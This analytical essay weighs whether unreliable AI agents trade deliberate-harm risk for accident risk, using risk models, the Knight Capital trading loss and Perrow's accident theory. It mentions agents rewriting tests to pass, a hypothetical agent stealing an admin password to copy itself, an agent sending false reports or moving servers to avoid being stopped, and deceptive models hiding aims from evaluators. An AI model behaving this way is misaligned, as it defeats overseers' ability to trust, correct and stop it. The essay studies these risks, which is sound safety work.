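An agent that often derails will seldom complete a long harmful plan, but each derailment could cause an accident. Some researchers therefore expect AI to do harm mainly through accidents, as factories and power plants do. If so, derailment exchanges the risk of deliberate harm for the risk of accidents. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how reliable agents are, how much people use them and how large an accident can get.

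### Where the claim comes from

In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein argues that a misaligned AI that consistently pursues a wrong goal could threaten humanity's existence if it were powerful enough, while one with no consistent goal poses risks "more in line with industrial accidents or misinformation". He thinks incoherence is the more likely problem in practice. He also thinks it would be less surprising, because it would be obvious throughout development, whereas a capable AI with a hidden aim might cooperate until that aim conflicted with human interests.

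Sohl-Dickstein's evidence is the small survey in which entities that seemed more intelligent also tended to seem less coherent. The participants were 14 scientists he knew, four of whom listed the machines, organisms, people and institutions to rank. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, he shuffled the lists, and he asked each person who ranked them about either intelligence or coherence, never both. These precautions reduce the risk that he steered the answers. But the coherence rankings differed widely between people, so the participants may have understood the question differently. He calls the result suggestive and adds that the pattern could end if very intelligent systems used their intelligence to make themselves more coherent.

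Hägele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their measurements of inconsistent errors. They expect that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. But their original blog post also warned that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", as quoted in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The revised post omits that sentence but keeps the comparison with industrial accidents.

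### Counting both dangers

A simple model puts the two dangers side by side. Let d be the chance that an agent derails at any given step, and n the number of steps in a harmful plan. Let S be the number of steps that all agents take before they finish or derail, and q the share of derailments that end in an irreversible loss. Then

chance of completing the plan = (1−d)^n

expected number of irreversible losses = S·d·q

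Suppose d is 1%, q is 0.1% and agents take a million steps. They derail 10,000 times and cause about ten losses. Now suppose d falls to 0.1% while use grows to ten million steps. The numbers of derailments and losses stay the same, but an agent's chance of completing a 500-step plan rises from 0.7% to 61%. These numbers, like the others in this model, are illustrative.

This can happen even if people don't give agents ten times as many jobs, because a more reliable agent keeps going for longer. On a 500-step job, an agent with a 1% chance of derailing at each step takes about 99 steps on average before it derails or finishes, while an agent with a 0.1% chance takes about 394.

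| | Less reliable agents | More reliable agents, same number of jobs | More reliable agents, more jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of derailing per step (d) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 500-step jobs started | 10,000 | 10,000 | 25,400 |
| Steps taken (S) | 1 million | 3.9 million | 10 million |
| Irreversible losses | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of completing a 500-step plan | 0.7% | 61% | 61% |

Making the agents ten times as reliable cuts losses by only 60% for the same jobs. If people then start about two and a half times as many jobs, losses return to their original number. Growing use may also explain part of the rise in reported accidents.

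The share q can also change. It falls when companies keep separate backups and rises when they give agents access to more important systems. A company that trusts its agents more because they seldom fail may well give them such access.

The formula for plans gives only the chance that an agent could complete a plan. An agent with no harmful aim poses no deliberate danger, however reliable it is. The model therefore supports the exchange claim only for agents that might try something harmful. Among those, agents that derail often are less likely to succeed and more likely to break something while trying.

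### When agents correct their mistakes

The model assumes that a derailed agent never recovers. Real agents sometimes do, and recovery affects plans and accidents differently.

Suppose an agent derails on 1% of steps but notices and corrects nine derailments in ten. Only one step in 1,000 takes it off course for good, so it completes a 500-step plan 61% of the time. But if it notices a derailment only after seeing the result of its action, it is too late to correct anything irreversible. The Claude Opus 5 agent that reset a live website recognised its mistake within minutes, but the data was already gone.

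In that case, 10,000 of the 500-step jobs would cause about 39 losses instead of ten, because each run would last longer and contain more slips. The agents would also finish about 6,060 jobs instead of 66, so losses per finished job would fall by about 96%. If the agents instead caught nine in ten mistakes before acting, the 10,000 jobs would cause about four losses, so the timing of an agent's checks matters as much as their quality.

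Hägele and colleagues tested averaging as a form of correction. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a science benchmark and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, to about a thirty-second of its original level for groups of 32, but the bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. A harness can let an agent undo changes to its files, but not emails or payments it has sent.

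### When many copies fail together

The expected number of losses is the same whether agents fail independently or all at once, but the worst case is much worse if they fail together. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing a database to an agent in a given year, the average is ten losses a year in both cases. If the losses are independent, between two and 20 companies lose a database in almost every year. If every company uses the same model in the same way and the failures always coincide, no company loses a database in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 do in the other year. A data recovery firm that could help ten customers probably couldn't help 1,000 on the same day.

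Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. If three programs each independently give a wrong output 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Among the 24 versions that failed at least once, simultaneous failures were significantly more common than independence would predict. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways.

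*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents, which used 23 models and three programming languages. They again found substantial shared failure. The paper also applies the point to companies that use the same model to write and test software, because the model will tend to miss the same flaws in testing that it tends to miss in writing.

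Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, reports that errors were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether other fields show the same pattern. If they do, better models could make accidents rarer but more likely to affect many users at once.

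Agents can also act alike without making any error. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that in coordination games, language models' choices were much more alike than people's when nothing rewarded agreement. People did far better than the models when the game rewarded choosing differently. If thousands of agents all responded to an outage by restarting the same service, they could overload it, even though restarting would be sensible for any one of them.

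Shared failures do have an advantage, because one repair can fix every copy. If a model reliably misreads a database option, its developer can correct the behaviour for all users after the first accident. This works only if the first accidents are few and somebody reports them before more happen.

### Agents prone to both dangers

An agent can pose both a deliberate danger and an accidental one, although the word "exchange" suggests it poses only one. In the model, an agent that completes 61% of 500-step plans derails in the other 39% of runs. If it has a harmful aim, it is a deliberate danger when it completes a plan and an accidental one when it derails.

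The dangers can also combine in one run. Suppose an agent sets out to copy itself to another machine, obtains an administrator's password, and then loses track of which server it is using. The plan has failed, but the agent now has more access than its task required, so its next mistaken command can destroy more.

Hägele and colleagues point out that developers may train a model towards a badly chosen goal, a danger that fits neither side of the exchange well. For example, a coding agent rewarded whenever its tests pass may learn to change the tests. Such an agent does what its training rewarded, so it is neither derailing nor pursuing a secret aim that its training failed to remove.

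The researchers divide a model's consistent error into the model's average departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what the developers wanted. They expect the first part to shrink towards zero, along with the random errors, as models improve, so a badly chosen training goal would account for most of the remaining error. On this view the exchange is temporary, because better training makes agents less accident-prone but also makes them pursue a bad goal more reliably.

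### Whether power matters more than coherence

Critics of Sohl-Dickstein's essay replied that harm depends on what a system can achieve, however incoherent it is. A person cleaning a bathroom kills countless amoebas without intending anything towards them. The amoebas may be more coherent than the person, since nearly everything they do serves their survival, but that doesn't protect them. A parliament whose members work against each other can still pass laws that bind everyone. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* applies the objection to the survey, arguing that coherence, as the participants understood it, seems unrelated to an entity's ability to harm others.

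Sohl-Dickstein allows for much of this in his essay. He suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If an AI's total capability doubles while that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, its effective capability rises by half, so it becomes more dangerous even though it is less coherent. He proposes measuring effective capability directly to settle the matter. Anthropic's successive risk reports suggest that it is rising.

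The debate resumed in February 2026 in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, where researchers behind the paper replied. One reply conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Another defended the central idea, arguing that if a model sometimes pursues a goal it wasn't trained for, it is "a much better position to be in" when that goal varies between copies and over time. Such a model would struggle to continue a plan for weeks or cooperate with other copies of itself.

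This is a good argument about plans that need many copies of an agent or a long time. It is weaker for accidents, because a thousand agents can each delete a database without sharing any purpose.

The two sides also disagree about models that deceive their developers. The critique's author argues that a deceptive model could look "incoherent" and friendly as long as anyone is measuring it. The reply from the paper's side is that it would pursue its own goal consistently, so the measure would count its behaviour as bias. Both can be true at different times. While such a model is hiding its aim, its only errors are ordinary slips that vary between attempts, so its error would look mostly random until it acted on the aim. A high incoherence score during testing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

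The paper's critic and defender also disagree about what developers are working towards. The critic points out that AI companies are putting great effort into systems that reliably solve hard problems over long periods. The defender answers that the companies are trying to reduce the total error, and that nobody is trying to change how much of it is random. For long plans, though, the total matters, because (1−d)^n depends on how often an agent goes wrong, not on whether its mistakes are random or always identical. If companies make errors rare, the few that remain will do little to stop a harmful plan, even if they are random.

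One commenter defended the research on narrower grounds, arguing that a highly competent system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, because it would keep choosing whatever served that goal best. Inconsistent failures therefore count somewhat against the idea that models become competent faster than they acquire the right goals. But the commenter called the paper's evidence about much more capable AI "extremely weak", which seems right.

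### A loss of $460 million without a goal

Accidents should be easier to stop than deliberate attacks, because an accident doesn't hide or adapt when people respond to it. But accidents can still cause enormous losses. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The software was an ordinary program with no language model and nothing like a goal of its own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the accident in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

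Knight's software filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was full. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight began installing new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer signaled it to stop.

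The software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over that period. The trades also moved prices, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, and others gained.

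Signs of the fault were visible to Knight's staff. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't linked to any automatic control on outgoing orders.

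Engineers then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which let Power Peg start on those as well. People can escalate a repair just as agents do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

The Knight case suggests that even visible accidents can be hard to contain, because people have to recognise what they are seeing and have a quick way to stop it. But Knight's staff eventually stopped the software, which did nothing to prevent them. An agent that wanted to keep trading might have sent false reports or moved to another server. With the same market access, it could have done considerably more damage.

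None of the well-documented accidents with AI agents caused a loss close to this one. This is probably less because of the agents themselves than because they mostly had access only to files, databases and email. Knight's software, by contrast, handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed US shares.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation for accidents of this kind in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however hard people try to prevent it. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help,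 because each one makes the system more complex.

The PocketOS deletion fits this description fairly well. The overly powerful token, the missing delay and the badly placed backups might each have gone unnoticed for years, but together they let one request delete everything. The hosting company later added a delay, which loosened the coupling.

Other agent accidents fit Perrow's theory badly. In the tilde deletion, one mistake in one command did all the damage, with no hidden interaction between failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires explaining how its parts interact, not just observing that the system is complicated.

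Perrow's critics dispute that such accidents are inevitable. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that have very few disasters despite running hazardous systems, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. They concluded that training, redundancy and constant attention to small errors can keep even complex systems safe. Engineers in systems safety, where Leveson is a leading figure, also think design can prevent accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety to AI, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so improving one component, such as the model, doesn't by itself make the system safe.

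The Knight Capital accident partly supports both sides. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, so it is hard to call the accident inevitable. But the missing check is much easier to identify afterwards. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

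Companies could easily respond to agent accidents in the same way, by prohibiting the command that caused the last accident while leaving the agent able to run other destructive ones. The theory doesn't predict how often large accidents will happen, but it gives a reason to expect worse ones as companies connect agents to each other and to payment systems, power grids or markets, where a mistake spreads before anyone can examine it.

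### Comparing the harm

Accidents will be more common than successful harmful plans for as long as few agents attempt such plans. To compare the total harm, one also needs to know how bad each outcome is. Let P be the chance of completing the plan, (1−d)^n, and let a be the share of runs in which an agent attempts one. For jobs and plans of the same length, the number of accidental losses for each completed plan is

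q(1−P) / (aP).

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful 500-step plan in one run out of 10,000, and q is still 0.1%. With a 1% derailment rate, about 1,500 accidental losses occur for each completed plan, so a plan would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful as a typical loss for the two dangers to be equal. With a 0.1% rate, the ratio falls to about 6.5, so a plan seven times as harmful as a typical loss would be the greater danger. Growing use increases both dangers by the same factor, so it doesn't change the comparison.

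Nobody knows the value of a, and it could be far lower than one in 10,000, or zero for some models. The formula also leaves out any monitoring that would catch a plan before it succeeds. But the ratio of 1,500 to 6.5 doesn't depend on a, so reducing the derailment rate from 1% to 0.1% makes completed plans about 230 times as important relative to accidents.

The worst accidents also differ in kind from the worst deliberate harms. The size of an accident depends on what the agent can reach and how long people take to stop it. Knight's system could reach a large amount of money, and people took 45 minutes to stop it. Correlated failures or tightly coupled systems can make the damage much greater, but people can normally start repairing it once the system is off. A plan to take lasting control would aim to prevent that repair. Averaging the two kinds of harm as if they differed only in size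 could therefore understate the danger from a completed plan.

Making agents more reliable reduces accidents per step but also makes it easier for them to complete long plans, including harmful ones. Limiting what agents can access reduces both accident risk and deliberate danger. An agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it by mistake or use it in a harmful plan.
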